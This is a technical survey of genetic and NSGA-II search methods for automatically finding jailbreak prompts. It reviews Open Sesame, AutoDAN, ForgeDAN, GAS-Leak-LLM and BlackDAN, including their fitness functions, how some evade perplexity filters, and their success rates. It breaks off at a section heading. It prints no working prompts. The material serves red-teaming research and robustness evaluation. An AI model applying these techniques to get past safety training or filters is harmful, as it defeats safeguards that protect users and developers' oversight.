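# Multi-objective evolutionary search for jailbreak prompts: success, stealthiness and relevance

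## Jailbreaks, black-box access and search with several goals

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its safety training or safeguards should prevent. A model trained only to predict text will go along with almost any request. Developers therefore train most public models to refuse certain kinds, such as requests for help with a chemical or biological attack, and many also filter the model's inputs and outputs. These measures tend to work on requests that resemble the ones in the training data, but a request with the same purpose in an unfamiliar form may still get an answer.

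People write many jailbreaks by hand, but researchers have also automated the search. One family of methods is modeled on biological evolution. A program keeps a set of candidate prompts, scores them, and produces new candidates from the better ones. Some of these programs pursue more than one goal. They look for a prompt that draws out a harmful answer, that a filter would miss, and whose answer fits the question. The techniques for handling several goals at once date from the 1990s and early 2000s and are not specific to language.

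Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injections, a related kind of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from a prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user. The outsider might, for example, get an AI assistant to leak the user's private data or send emails the user never authorised. The searches described here are almost all for jailbreaks.

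### Why people search for jailbreaks

A model can refuse nearly every plainly stated harmful request and still have very little protection against attacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with as many as 99.4% under attack.

FAR.AI, the research organisation that published that test, had run a similar one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro six months earlier. Its *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak developed for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. So outside testing can also show whether a developer has fixed a publicly known weakness.

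Developers of jailbreak defences often test them on a fixed set of old jailbreaks, so a good result shows only that the defence stops those. Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defence. They used such attacks to break 12 published defences. For most of these, the attack success rate (the share of test requests on which the attack counts as successful) exceeded 90%, while the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

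A search that finds a jailbreak shows that the model has a weakness, and we can accept that result without trusting the search method, provided the model's answer really is harmful. A failed search shows much less, because a better search, or the same one with more computing time, might have succeeded. This is a large part of why researchers keep building stronger search methods even when the existing ones already work on most models.

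### What the attacker can see

The possible searches depend on how much of the target model (the model under attack) the attacker can see. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Nasr and colleagues use three levels of access.

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's architecture, its parameters and its internal states as it runs, and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how a small change to the input would shift the output, which helps the attacker choose what to change. This is harder with text than with images, because a picture can change by a tiny amount, while swapping even one word can alter the model's behaviour in ways the gradient did not predict. GCG, a well-known gradient method from 2023, tunes a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 500 steps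 with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself.

Black-box access means that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the model's weights, gradients or internal states. Some systems return output scores, the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, along with the generated text. Others, such as ordinary chat windows, return only the text.

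An attacker who cannot see output scores can miss large improvements to a prompt. Suppose a change raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. An attacker who sees the scores may be able to detect this thousandfold increase, but one who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal both times and have no sign that the second prompt was better. A search on text alone therefore needs another way to measure progress, usually a second model that grades the answers.

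Classifications of attacker knowledge vary. A NIST presentation by Vassilev uses white-box, gray-box and black-box levels, with gray-box meaning partial knowledge. White-box methods can also work against models whose internals are hidden. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that researchers had found on small models with public weights and that then transferred directly to frontier systems.

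### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm suits the text-only setting because it needs only a way to score candidates and a way to vary them. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as the same loop of trying, scoring and revising. Their example of a search-based attack was a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the changes.

The program starts with a population, often a random one, and scores each member with a fitness function. It then picks parents, commonly by binary tournament, which draws two members at random and keeps the better one. Better candidates become parents more often, but a middling candidate is still picked whenever it is drawn with a worse one.

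Next, crossover and mutation produce new candidates. Crossover, also called recombination, exchanges parts of two parents so that a child may inherit what was good in each. For example, if the parents 11110000 and 00111100 exchange their first three bits, the children are 00110000 and 11111100. Mutation then makes small random changes, for example by flipping each bit with a probability of one in eight, which changes one bit per child on average. Without mutation, the population could only reshuffle material it already had.

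Finally, the program scores the children and selects which candidates to keep for the next round. Each round is called a generation, and the program repeats the process until it reaches a limit or the results stop improving.

The procedure is not limited to bit strings. Emmerich and Deutz (2018) point out in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* that the selection step can stay the same from one kind of problem to the next, while crossover and mutation have to suit the type of candidate. In jailbreak search, the candidates are pieces of text, which are harder to score. The fitness function of a classical test problem is a formula that takes very little computation to evaluate, whereas a prompt can be scored only after the target model has answered it and something has graded the answer.

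### Success, stealthiness and relevance

The fitness function can measure success, meaning whether the target model produced the harmful content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *BlackDAN* that searching for success alone can produce attacks that are easy to recognise, or answers that have little to do with the question. They add two goals: stealthiness, which is how hard an attack is to detect, and semantic relevance, which is how closely the response fits the request. Researchers usually measure relevance by turning both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and checking how similar the two lists are.

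A response can easily meet one of these goals without meeting another. A model may respond to a request about one crime with a lurid passage about a different one, which a safety classifier would mark as harmful although it is useless to the person who asked. A polite refusal that restates the question at length is entirely safe, but its embedding may be very close to that of the request, which can give it a high relevance score. This happens because embedding similarity measures whether two texts share a topic, and a refusal usually stays on topic.

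A prompt's stealthiness can vary separately from its success and relevance. Some successful prompts contain near-gibberish, which a filter can catch by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A prompt in fluent English passes such a filter, but the model may still refuse it. Stealthiness also depends on which detector is used and what it checks, so fluency does not help a prompt get past a filter that checks only the model's answers.

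The success score is only as reliable as the judge, the rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success, and judges make many mistakes. Each goal yields a number, so a candidate has several scores instead of one. The program then needs a way to choose between two candidates when each scores better on a different goal.

### How NSGA-II ranks candidates

The most popular algorithm for search with several goals is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced it. NSGA-II compares candidates using an idea usually called Pareto dominance, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. If each of two candidates is better on some goal, neither dominates,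 and this test favors neither. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

Six abstract candidates will show how it works. Each has a score between 0 and 1 on two goals, and higher is better on both. (Much of the literature minimises, which turns the inequalities round and changes nothing else.)

| Candidate | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
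| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | about 1.29 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | infinite |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | not needed |
| F | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 | not needed |

B dominates E because it is better on goal 1 and equal on goal 2. C also dominates E, as it is better on both goals. B, C and E all dominate F because they are better on both goals, but A does not, because it scores 0.2 on goal 2 and F scores 0.3. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, because from A to D each candidate scores lower on goal 1 and higher on goal 2 than the one before it.

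To sort the candidates into fronts, the program records how many others dominate each candidate and which ones that candidate dominates. A, B, C and D have a count of zero and form the first front. The program then removes them and lowers the count of each remaining candidate by one for every removed candidate that dominated it. E, which was dominated by B and C, drops from two to zero and forms the second front. F drops from three to one because E still dominates it. Removing E brings F's count to zero, so F alone forms the third front.

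This bookkeeping was one of the improvements over the original NSGA. Deb and colleagues calculated that the older sorting method took on the order of MN³ operations, for M goals and a population of N, and they reduced this to the order of MN². With two goals and 100 candidates, that cuts roughly two million steps to twenty thousand. The reduction mattered a great deal in 2002, but it matters little in a jailbreak search, where every new candidate requires a call to a large language model and sorting is a tiny share of the computation with either method.

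Fronts alone do not settle who survives. Say the population size is three, and A to F are three parents together with their three children. Three places are open, and the first front has four members. NSGA-II breaks the tie by preferring candidates with more empty space around them, so that the survivors spread out along the front and do not bunch up in one part of it. Its measure of empty space is the crowding distance. For a candidate x the formula is

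d(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where the sum runs over the goals, uᵢ and lᵢ are the scores of x's nearest neighbours above and below it on goal i, and maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest scores on that goal within the front. Candidates at either end of a goal have a neighbour on one side only, and the algorithm gives them an infinite distance.

A and D are at the ends of the front on both goals, so both get an infinite crowding distance. On goal 1, B's neighbours are A at 0.9 and C at 0.6. The front runs from 0.2 to 0.9, a range of 0.7, so B gets 0.3/0.7. On goal 2, its neighbours are C at 0.6 and A at 0.2, which adds 0.4/0.7 for a total of 1.0. For C, the two terms are 0.5/0.7 and 0.4/0.7, which add up to about 1.29. C's crowding distance is larger than B's, so A, C and D survive and B is dropped. With five places, the whole first front and E would have survived, and the program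 would not have needed crowding distance.

Dividing by the range keeps a goal from outweighing the others just because its scale is wider. If a judge scores success from 1 to 10 and relevance from 0 to 1, raw differences in success would usually far outweigh those in relevance. Dominance doesn't need this division, because it compares success only with success and relevance only with relevance.

In each generation, NSGA-II breeds N children from N parents, using binary tournaments to select which parents mate. A candidate wins a tournament if it is in the better front or, within the same front, has the larger crowding distance. The program then pools the parents and children and sorts all 2N candidates into fronts. It adds whole fronts to the next generation, best first, until one no longer fits, and fills the remaining places with the members of that front that have the largest crowding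 distances.

The word "elitist" in the title of the 2002 paper refers to pooling parents with children, so that a worse child never replaces a good candidate merely because the candidate is older. This has a drawback with language models. The same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, so a candidate that was lucky once may survive for many generations unless the program scores it again.

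The original algorithm also has a weakness in how it trims the last front. It computes all the distances once, then removes every candidate it has no room for. If five candidates sit close together, all five count as crowded and may be removed, even though one was worth keeping. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, describe a variant that removes one candidate at a time and updates the neighbours' distances after each removal. This variant has been proven to approximate the Pareto front better on a simple problem with two goals.

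Deb and colleagues compared the original NSGA-II with two rival algorithms on nine test problems with two goals each, allowing up to 25,000 evaluations per run. NSGA-II spread its solutions best on all nine and came closest to the true Pareto front on seven. The problems were mathematical functions with known answers, and evaluating them 25,000 times took very little computation, but the same number of calls to a commercial language model would be expensive.

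### Measuring a whole front

A search with several goals returns a set of solutions rather than a single best score, so two searches are harder to compare. Researchers usually reduce each set to one number, the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of goal space that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point.

With two goals, the hypervolume is an area. For the front A, B, C, D and the reference point (0, 0), this area divides into four horizontal strips. The strip from 0 to 0.2 on goal 2 extends to A, so it is 0.9 wide and has an area of 0.18. The strip from 0.2 to 0.5 extends to B, so it is 0.7 wide and adds 0.21. The strips from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.9 extend to C and D, and each adds 0.06. The hypervolume is 0.51. E and F add nothing because they lie inside this region.

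The same calculation shows how much each member contributes to the area. Without B the area falls to 0.48, so B contributes 0.03. A and C contribute 0.04 each, and D contributes 0.06. Some algorithms select directly on these contributions. SMS-EMOA, which Emmerich and Deutz describe alongside NSGA-II, adds one child at a time and discards the member of the worst front that contributes least. Of these four it would discard B, as NSGA-II does by a different method.

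Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, attribute the measure's popularity to two properties. It reflects both closeness to the true front and good spread in a single number. It is also consistent with dominance: if every point in one set is matched or dominated by a point in another, and the sets differ, the second set has the larger hypervolume.

A set with a larger hypervolume does not necessarily dominate the other, and it can be worse for a given purpose. C alone covers 0.36, while A and D together cover only 0.32, yet C dominates neither of them, and somebody who cared mostly about goal 1 would prefer A. The choice of reference point also affects the result. Moving it from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2) shrinks the area of the original front to 0.19, and A and D then contribute nothing, although D was the largest contributor before. A hypervolume figure therefore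 means little without its reference point, and two figures are comparable only if they use the same one.

The other drawback Guerreiro and colleagues stress is computing time. The calculation is quick with two or three goals, but it is #P-hard for an arbitrary number of goals, so nobody expects an efficient exact method.

### Adding the goals together

A simpler alternative is to multiply the score for each goal by a weight, add up the results, and run an ordinary genetic algorithm on the total.

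A weighted sum is a respectable way to combine the goals. Emmerich and Deutz prove that if every weight is above zero, the candidate with the highest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front. Any candidate that dominated it would score at least as well on every goal and better on at least one, and so would have a higher sum, which is a contradiction. A weighted sum also gives a single answer, whereas NSGA-II gives a set of candidates from which someone still has to choose.

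The difficulty is that the weights must set how much each goal counts before anyone has seen which trade-offs are possible. In the example, equal weights give B and C 0.60 each and A and D 0.55. If the weight on goal 1 is w and the weight on goal 2 is 1 − w, then A wins for w above 0.6, B between 0.5 and 0.6, C between about 0.43 and 0.5, and D below that. Moving w from 0.42 to 0.61 is therefore enough to make each of the four win in turn. It is hard to find a principled reason to weight success at 0.55 and relevance at 0.45 rather than the reverse, yet the first choice selects B and the second selects C.

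A weighted sum can also miss part of the front. Without B and C, E joins A and D on the first front because no remaining candidate dominates it, and it is the only balanced candidate of the three. E's total is 0.5 for any weights that add up to one, but either A or D always scores at least 0.55, so no choice of weights picks E. This happens because E lies below the straight line from A to D, and a weighted sum never selects such points. Repeating the search with different weights does not help, and it multiplies the number of queries.

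This blind spot matters for jailbreaks. If goal 1 is success and goal 2 is relevance, D is something like a polite refusal that stays on topic, and A is harmful text about the wrong subject. Neither is much use to someone testing whether a model gives real help with a harmful request. E, which has middling scores on both goals, may be the most informative of the three.

Other ways of combining goals avoid the problem caused by the dent. The Chebychev method, which Emmerich and Deutz also cover, measures how far each candidate falls short of the best known score on each goal and ranks candidates by their largest shortfall. The best known score here is 0.9 on each goal. With equal weights, A and D each fall short by 0.7 on their weak goal, while E falls short by only 0.4 on both, so E wins.

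A tester can also make one of the goals a requirement instead of trading it off against the others, for instance that a prompt must pass a certain filter. Deb and colleagues built this into NSGA-II by changing the definition of dominance. A candidate that meets the requirement dominates any candidate that does not. If both candidates fail, the one that fails by less dominates, and if both pass, the usual comparison applies.

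NSGA-II gives A and D infinite crowding distance because they are the extremes, so they survive as long as they stay on the first front and the population has room for that front's extremes. They may be valuable as parents, since a child of A and D could be both harmful and relevant, but they are poor results. The algorithm can't distinguish a prompt that is useful as a parent from one that is a good result. Somebody still has to choose from the final front, and the reported success rate can depend a good deal on how they choose.

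### When there are many goals

Dominance sorts candidates quite well with two goals, but less well with each goal added. If scores are random and independent, the chance that a given candidate beats another on every goal is one in four with two goals, one in eight with three, and about one in a thousand with ten. A candidate needs only one good score to escape domination, and it is more likely to have one when there are more goals.

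In *Evolutionary many-objective optimization*, Ishibuchi, Tsukamoto and Nojima (2008) drew 200 random candidates at a time and counted how many were not dominated by any other. The share was about 20% with four goals and almost 100% with more than ten. They then ran NSGA-II for 100,000 generations on knapsack problems, which involve choosing items to maximise several totals at once without exceeding weight limits. On the four-goal problem, selection pushed the non-dominated share above the random level, to well over half of the combined pool of parents and children after roughly the first 50 generations. The first front then fills every place in the next generation, so sorting into fronts no longer distinguishes between candidates, and crowding distance alone determines which ones survive.

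Crowding distance serves only as a tie-breaker, and it favours candidates that are spread out. In these runs, progress towards the middle of the front slowed as goals were added. With four and six goals, the best total score in the population rose and then fell, which did not happen with two. Ishibuchi and colleagues give an example with five goals, in which one candidate does well on all five and another does badly on four but has the best score on the fifth. Neither dominates the other, and NSGA-II ranks the second higher because its crowding distance is infinite.

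They tried two small repairs. One gave the extreme candidates a distance of zero instead of infinity. The other added the sum of all the goals to each separate goal, which reintroduces a little of the weighted sum. Both repairs moved the population closer to the front but made it less varied.

Zheng and Doerr found a separate fault, this one in crowding distance, that begins at three goals. In their test problem, every possible solution is Pareto optimal, so dominance plays no role and the only task is to cover the whole front. NSGA-II does this efficiently with two goals. With three or more goals, they proved that it needs exponential time even with a large population, and that it misses a constant fraction of the front throughout that time.

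The cause is that the formula treats each goal separately. This does no harm on a front with two goals, because sorting the candidates by one goal reverses their order on the other, so neighbours on one are neighbours on both. With more goals, a candidate can have close neighbours on every goal separately and still be far from all of them. Zheng and Doerr give an example with five candidates scored on four goals. One pair scores (99, 101, 0, 200) and (101, 99, 0, 200), another pair scores (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99), and the fifth candidate scores 100 on every goal. The members of each pair are close together, and the fifth candidate is far from both pairs. But on each goal its score falls between a 99 and a 101, so its crowding distance is only 8/101, or about 0.08. Every other candidate gets at least 3.9, so the search removes the most isolated candidate first.

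NSGA-III replaces crowding distance with a set of reference points spread across goal space, and Zheng and Doerr cite a proof that it does not have the same difficulty. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) keeps the original algorithm but corrects its crowding distance.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to jailbreak search. The proof concerns covering an entire front, and a tester who wants only a handful of working prompts can accept gaps in it. The weakening of dominance matters more, because it slows the whole search and every wasted generation uses up queries. Success, stealthiness and relevance are only three goals, which is few compared with the knapsack experiments, but a designer who gives each filter its own stealthiness score, or each judge its own success score, would soon have six or eight.

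## Open Sesame and AutoDAN: genetic search with one score

The first genetic searches for jailbreaks, Open Sesame and AutoDAN, appeared about a month apart in 2023. Both ranked candidates by a single score, so they didn't need dominance or crowding distance. They attacked small open models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. They are still worth studying because later designers took what their scores left out and added it as extra goals.

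### Open Sesame: a universal suffix from random tokens

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, looked for a universal jailbreak, a single string of tokens that works when added to the end of almost any harmful request. They had black-box access, meaning they saw only the text of the target model's answers. Each candidate was a list of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, and the first population was random. The search was close to a textbook genetic algorithm, with binary tournaments, one-point crossover and a mutation step that replaced random tokens. The best fifth of each population survived unchanged.

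To measure progress from text alone, Lapid and colleagues compared the model's answers with the opening of a compliant answer. The fitness of a suffix s was

f(s) = average over requests x of cos(E(M(x + s)), E(t))

where M(x + s) is the model's answer to request x with the suffix attached, t is the compliant opening, and E turns a text into an embedding. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They aimed at an opening because a harmful request has many possible answers and no single correct one. Similarity also changes by degrees, so a hesitant refusal can score higher than a flat one, and the search can make progress before any request succeeds.

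Averaging over many requests makes the suffix universal. Scoring every candidate on every request would have taken many more queries, so the program drew a new random sample of 50 requests in each generation. Over 100 generations, this came to 50,000 queries with 10 candidates and 150,000 with 30.

The requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests published with the GCG attack. Lapid and colleagues evolved suffixes on 70% of the requests and tested them on the rest. Without a suffix, Vicuna-7b complied 0.6% of the time and Llama-2-7b-chat 16.3%. With an evolved suffix, average compliance rose to 94 to 96% for Vicuna and about 98 to 99% for Llama 2, depending on which embedding model the search used. Tripling the number of queries made little difference.

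These rates come from a lenient test. The researchers instructed the models to begin with the compliant opening if they knew the answer, and with a negative phrase otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained that exact opening and none of a few refusal phrases. The test did not measure whether the rest of the answer was harmful or even relevant. One success printed in the paper, a reply to a request about poisoning, turns into advice on garden pests. Oddly, Llama 2 was also the easier target, though it was much the harder of the two in AutoDAN's tests. Perhaps it was better at following the instruction about how to begin.

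Another problem, which Lapid and colleagues acknowledged, was that the evolved suffixes consisted of "garbage" tokens that a perplexity check might detect. The fitness function did not penalize such tokens because it scored only the answer. In the same month, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) showed in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that perplexity checks caught practically all of GCG's gibberish suffixes.

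### AutoDAN: a search on two levels

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed *AutoDAN* to automatically generate prompts that read like the ones people write. They started with a jailbreak that users had written and had GPT-4 reword it to produce a varied first population.

AutoDAN called its algorithm hierarchical because the search worked on two levels. On the lower level, it scored each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contained it, smoothed with the word's earlier score. High-scoring words then replaced near-synonyms in other prompts. After every five rounds of this, the search ran one round on the upper level, where parents exchanged whole sentences. The best tenth of the population survived unchanged, and a language model occasionally mutated a child by rewording it.

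The fitness of a prompt J for a request Q was the log-probability that the target model would begin its answer with a fixed compliant opening, made up of the tokens r₁ to rₖ:

S(J) = log P(r₁, …, rₖ | J, Q) = Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | J, Q, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The whole opening has a probability of 0.01, so the prompt scores about −4.6. From a much lower starting probability, a thousandfold rise would add 6.9 to the score, but an attacker who sees only text could easily miss it.

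AutoDAN's search needs no gradients, but it is not black-box, because it needs the probability of an opening that the model may never have produced, and an ordinary chat window does not show that probability. Among later papers, *REPRO* (2026) lists AutoDAN as white-box, while *ForgeDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as black-box. Liu and colleagues, who developed AutoDAN, described their main goal as white-box testing.

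To attack closed models, they evolved prompts on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked 66% of the time on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and those evolved on Vicuna worked 71% of the time. Fewer than 1% worked on GPT-4.

The main experiments used all 520 AdvBench requests and counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. GPT-2, an older language model, measured the prompts' perplexity.

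| Method | Success, Vicuna-7b | Perplexity, Vicuna-7b | Success, Llama 2 | Perplexity, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting prompt | 34.2% | 23 | 2.3% | 23 |
| GCG | 97.1% | 1,532 | 45.4% | 1,028 |
| AutoDAN, one level | 97.3% | 37 | 56.2% | 40 |
| AutoDAN, two levels | 97.7% | 46 | 60.8% | 54 |

Liu and colleagues then added a filter that rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than AdvBench's requests. GCG's success rate fell to 39% on Vicuna and to zero on Llama 2, while AutoDAN's did not change.

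AutoDAN also reports how much each part of its design contributed on Llama 2. A one-level search from a generic starting text succeeded 27% of the time. Starting from the hand-written jailbreak raised this to 42%, using a language model for rewording raised it to 56%, and adding the second level raised it to 61%. The hand-written jailbreak helped the search considerably, but it almost never worked on Llama 2 by itself.

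### Readable prompts without a readability goal

AutoDAN's prompts are readable because the search starts with readable text and changes it in ways that mostly keep it readable. The fitness function doesn't include perplexity, so a clumsy prompt ranks above a fluent one if it makes the compliant opening even slightly more likely.

The table shows some drift of this kind. Perplexity rose from 23 for the starting prompt to about 40 with the one-level search and about 50 with the two-level search. (On a third model, Guanaco, the second level made almost no difference.) These prompts still passed the filter, so the drift did not affect the result in this experiment. However, the search could not have adapted to a stricter filter, or to one that recognised rewordings of well-known jailbreaks. If stealthiness had been a goal, the fitness would have included the detector's score, and selection could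 have favoured prompts that this detector missed.

Adding the goal does not guarantee that the search can meet it, however. Jain and colleagues gave GCG a combined loss

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

where L_target is low when the compliant opening is likely, L_ppl is low when the prompt has low perplexity, and α sets the balance between them. As α increased, the success rate soon fell below that of the plain requests with no attack at all. The optimiser could not find text that did well on both terms.

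A different system, also called AutoDAN (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), did manage this using gradients and a weighted sum of jailbreaking and readability. Its prompts passed perplexity filters while keeping a high success rate. It writes the prompt from left to right, one token at a time, and chooses each token partly by how naturally it follows the text so far. GCG instead swaps tokens anywhere in a string of fixed length, where one change can make the surrounding text less readable. The two teams had much the same pair of goals, so the difference in results probably came from how their searches produced new candidates. Liu and colleagues had also dealt with how candidates are produced, though they left stealthiness out of the score.

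### Compliant openings and irrelevant answers

AutoDAN's fitness function also doesn't measure what comes after the opening of a response. Liu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes neither refused nor answered but wrote something off-topic, which their refusal-phrase test counted as a success. They therefore added a second test, in which GPT-4 judged whether a response essentially answered the request.

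Replacing the phrase list with the new judge lowered the two-level search's success rate on Vicuna from 97.7% to 91.7%. The one-level version scored higher under the new judge, at 95.0%, so the more elaborate search did not produce more real answers on that model. On Llama 2, the two-level search's rate rose from 60.8% to 65.6%, probably because the phrase list had also rejected real answers that came with a warning.

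Liu and colleagues checked the new judge, GPT-4, against the majority view of five people on 50 responses. GPT-4 matched the majority on 45 and marked the other five as successes when the majority had not, for a total of 12 successes against 7. The choice of judge can change results far more than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, re-ran AutoDAN on Vicuna and got success rates of 100%, 4% and 64% from three judges.

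A better judge corrects the reported rate, but the search still rewards the opening. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG, which optimises for the same kind of opening, against four models and labelled 800 responses by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed to produce a response that was complete, on-topic and realistic. Prompts that made the opening more likely got fewer refusals but more incomplete or unfaithful answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

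A weak search could still have caused this, so the team removed the search and wrote the opening into the model's response themselves, then let the model continue. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) similarly reports that attacks generally fail when the target opening is unlikely, but that a likely opening does not separate successes from failures. Raising the probability of the opening therefore helps at first, but that probability stops being informative at about the point where a search would need to start evaluating the answer itself.

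### ForgeDAN: similarity to a harmful response

ForgeDAN, from November 2025, uses a single fitness score of the same form as Open Sesame's, but compares the model's response with a harmful reference response for each request. This should favour relevant answers. But in AdvBench the reference is only a sentence that agrees to the request and restates it, so a response can score well by agreeing and staying on topic, without giving much help.

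The search is small, with 10 candidates and at most five generations. Each generation keeps the best two candidates and fills the other places with mutated prompts, without crossover. The search discards mutated prompts whose similarity to the starting template falls below a threshold, but it doesn't otherwise optimize for similarity. Similarity to the template also doesn't measure how hard a prompt is to detect. Cheng and colleagues call their prompts natural and stealthy, but they report no perplexity scores and no test against a filter.

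Their judge uses two classifiers, one for whether the model complied and one for whether the content is harmful. A success needs both, which rules out polite refusals and harmless answers. However, the program judges the best candidate in every generation and stops at the first success, so the classifiers have up to five chances per request to err in the attack's favour. The reported rates come from these same classifiers.

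| Target model | ForgeDAN | AutoDAN | Hand-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.3% | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 26.5% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.7% | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| TranSpec-13B (proprietary) | 55.0% | 44.6% | 41.0% |

On 137 harmful requests from a company's real chat logs, ForgeDAN's rates were similar, from 56% to 100%. The comparison with AutoDAN is less convincing. On Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN's prompts worked 26.5% of the time on the requests they had evolved for, but 62.9% of the time on different requests. One would expect prompts to work better on the requests they had evolved for, as Liu and colleagues had found, so the 26.5% figure may understate what AutoDAN can do.

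Cheng and colleagues also replaced the parts of ForgeDAN one at a time. With AutoDAN's probability-based fitness, success on Gemma fell from 98.3% to 5.8%, whereas limiting the mutations to one simple kind reduced success much less. With a refusal-phrase judge, success on Qwen fell from 87.5% to 1.9%, even though such judges are usually lenient. This is probably because the judge also ends the search, and a lenient one ends it at the first response that isn't a refusal, harmful or not.

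### GAS-Leak-LLM: suffixes again

In June 2026, Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, went back to evolving universal suffixes with black-box access. They used 10 candidates and 100 generations, as in Open Sesame's smallest runs, but a different fitness function:

F(s) = average over requests of [sim(response, target) − sim(response, refusal)]

Here sim is a similarity score from a language model, the target is the compliant response listed in AdvBench, and the refusal is a typical one. Responses with stock refusal phrases score −1. Subtracting the second term penalises a refusal that restates the question, which would otherwise look relevant. But the formula is a weighted sum, so a response with similarities of 0.7 to the target and 0.2 to the refusal gets the same score as one with 0.5 and 0.

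Anifer and colleagues found that adding a suffix raised the success rate on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 6.0% to 17.8%. On this model, suffixes built from readable sentences succeeded 19.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% for suffixes of random tokens. Readability and success did not conflict here, although the suffixes were not tested against a perplexity filter. Qwen2.5-3B complied 92.9% of the time with no suffix, and every suffix they tried lowered that rate slightly.

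The paper attributes the gap between the two models to instruction tuning, which the Llama model had and the Qwen model lacked. The models also come from different developers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of tuning from other differences between them. The system prompt already asked for a compliant opening, as Open Sesame's instructions had, so some of Qwen's 92.9% may reflect the model following that instruction.

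These tests counted a response as a success if its fitness was at least 0.6, so the search and the evaluation used the same score. Both also used the same 520 requests, with none held back for testing. The rise on Llama shows that the suffixes brought more responses close to the target text, but no separate judge checked whether those responses contained harmful help.

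## BlackDAN: harmfulness and relevance as separate goals

A search that combines harmfulness and relevance into a single score has to fix their relative weights in advance. BlackDAN, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2024 and revised twice by the end of November, treats them as separate goals. It ranks prompts with NSGA-II, which sorts candidates by Pareto dominance and then by how far their scores are from those of other candidates.

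BlackDAN produces new prompts much as the genetic AutoDAN does. It starts from a prototype prompt, recombines parent prompts at the sentence level, and mutates them by replacing words with synonyms. Wang and colleagues do not identify the prototype. The choice may matter a good deal, because a better starting text considerably improved AutoDAN's results.

### The two fitness functions

The harmfulness score comes from Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. If the target model gives response R to prompt P and request Q, the score is

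f₁(P, Q) = log p(unsafe | R)

where p(unsafe | R) is the probability that Llama Guard 2 gives to the unsafe label after reading R. The relevance score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the request and the response:

f₂(P, Q) = cos(E(Q), E(R))

Here E is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public embedding model. Higher is better for the attacker on both scores.

AutoDAN needed probabilities from the target model. BlackDAN gets its probabilities from a classifier that the attacker runs, so it is black-box and needs only the text of the target's responses. It also scores the whole response, whereas AutoDAN scored the chance of a compliant opening. But if the classifier, Llama Guard 2, wrongly marks a harmless response as unsafe, the prompt that produced it is as likely to survive selection as one that produced a harmful response.

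Taking the logarithm changes the crowding distance but not dominance, which depends only on which of two scores is higher. Suppose three responses have unsafe probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.9. The gap between the first two is 11% of the range on the plain scale but 68% on the logarithmic scale. BlackDAN therefore puts more weight on variety among responses that the classifier scores as mostly safe. This could help early in a search, when these may be the only responses available, but later they take up places that more harmful responses could have had.

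### Picking a response from the front

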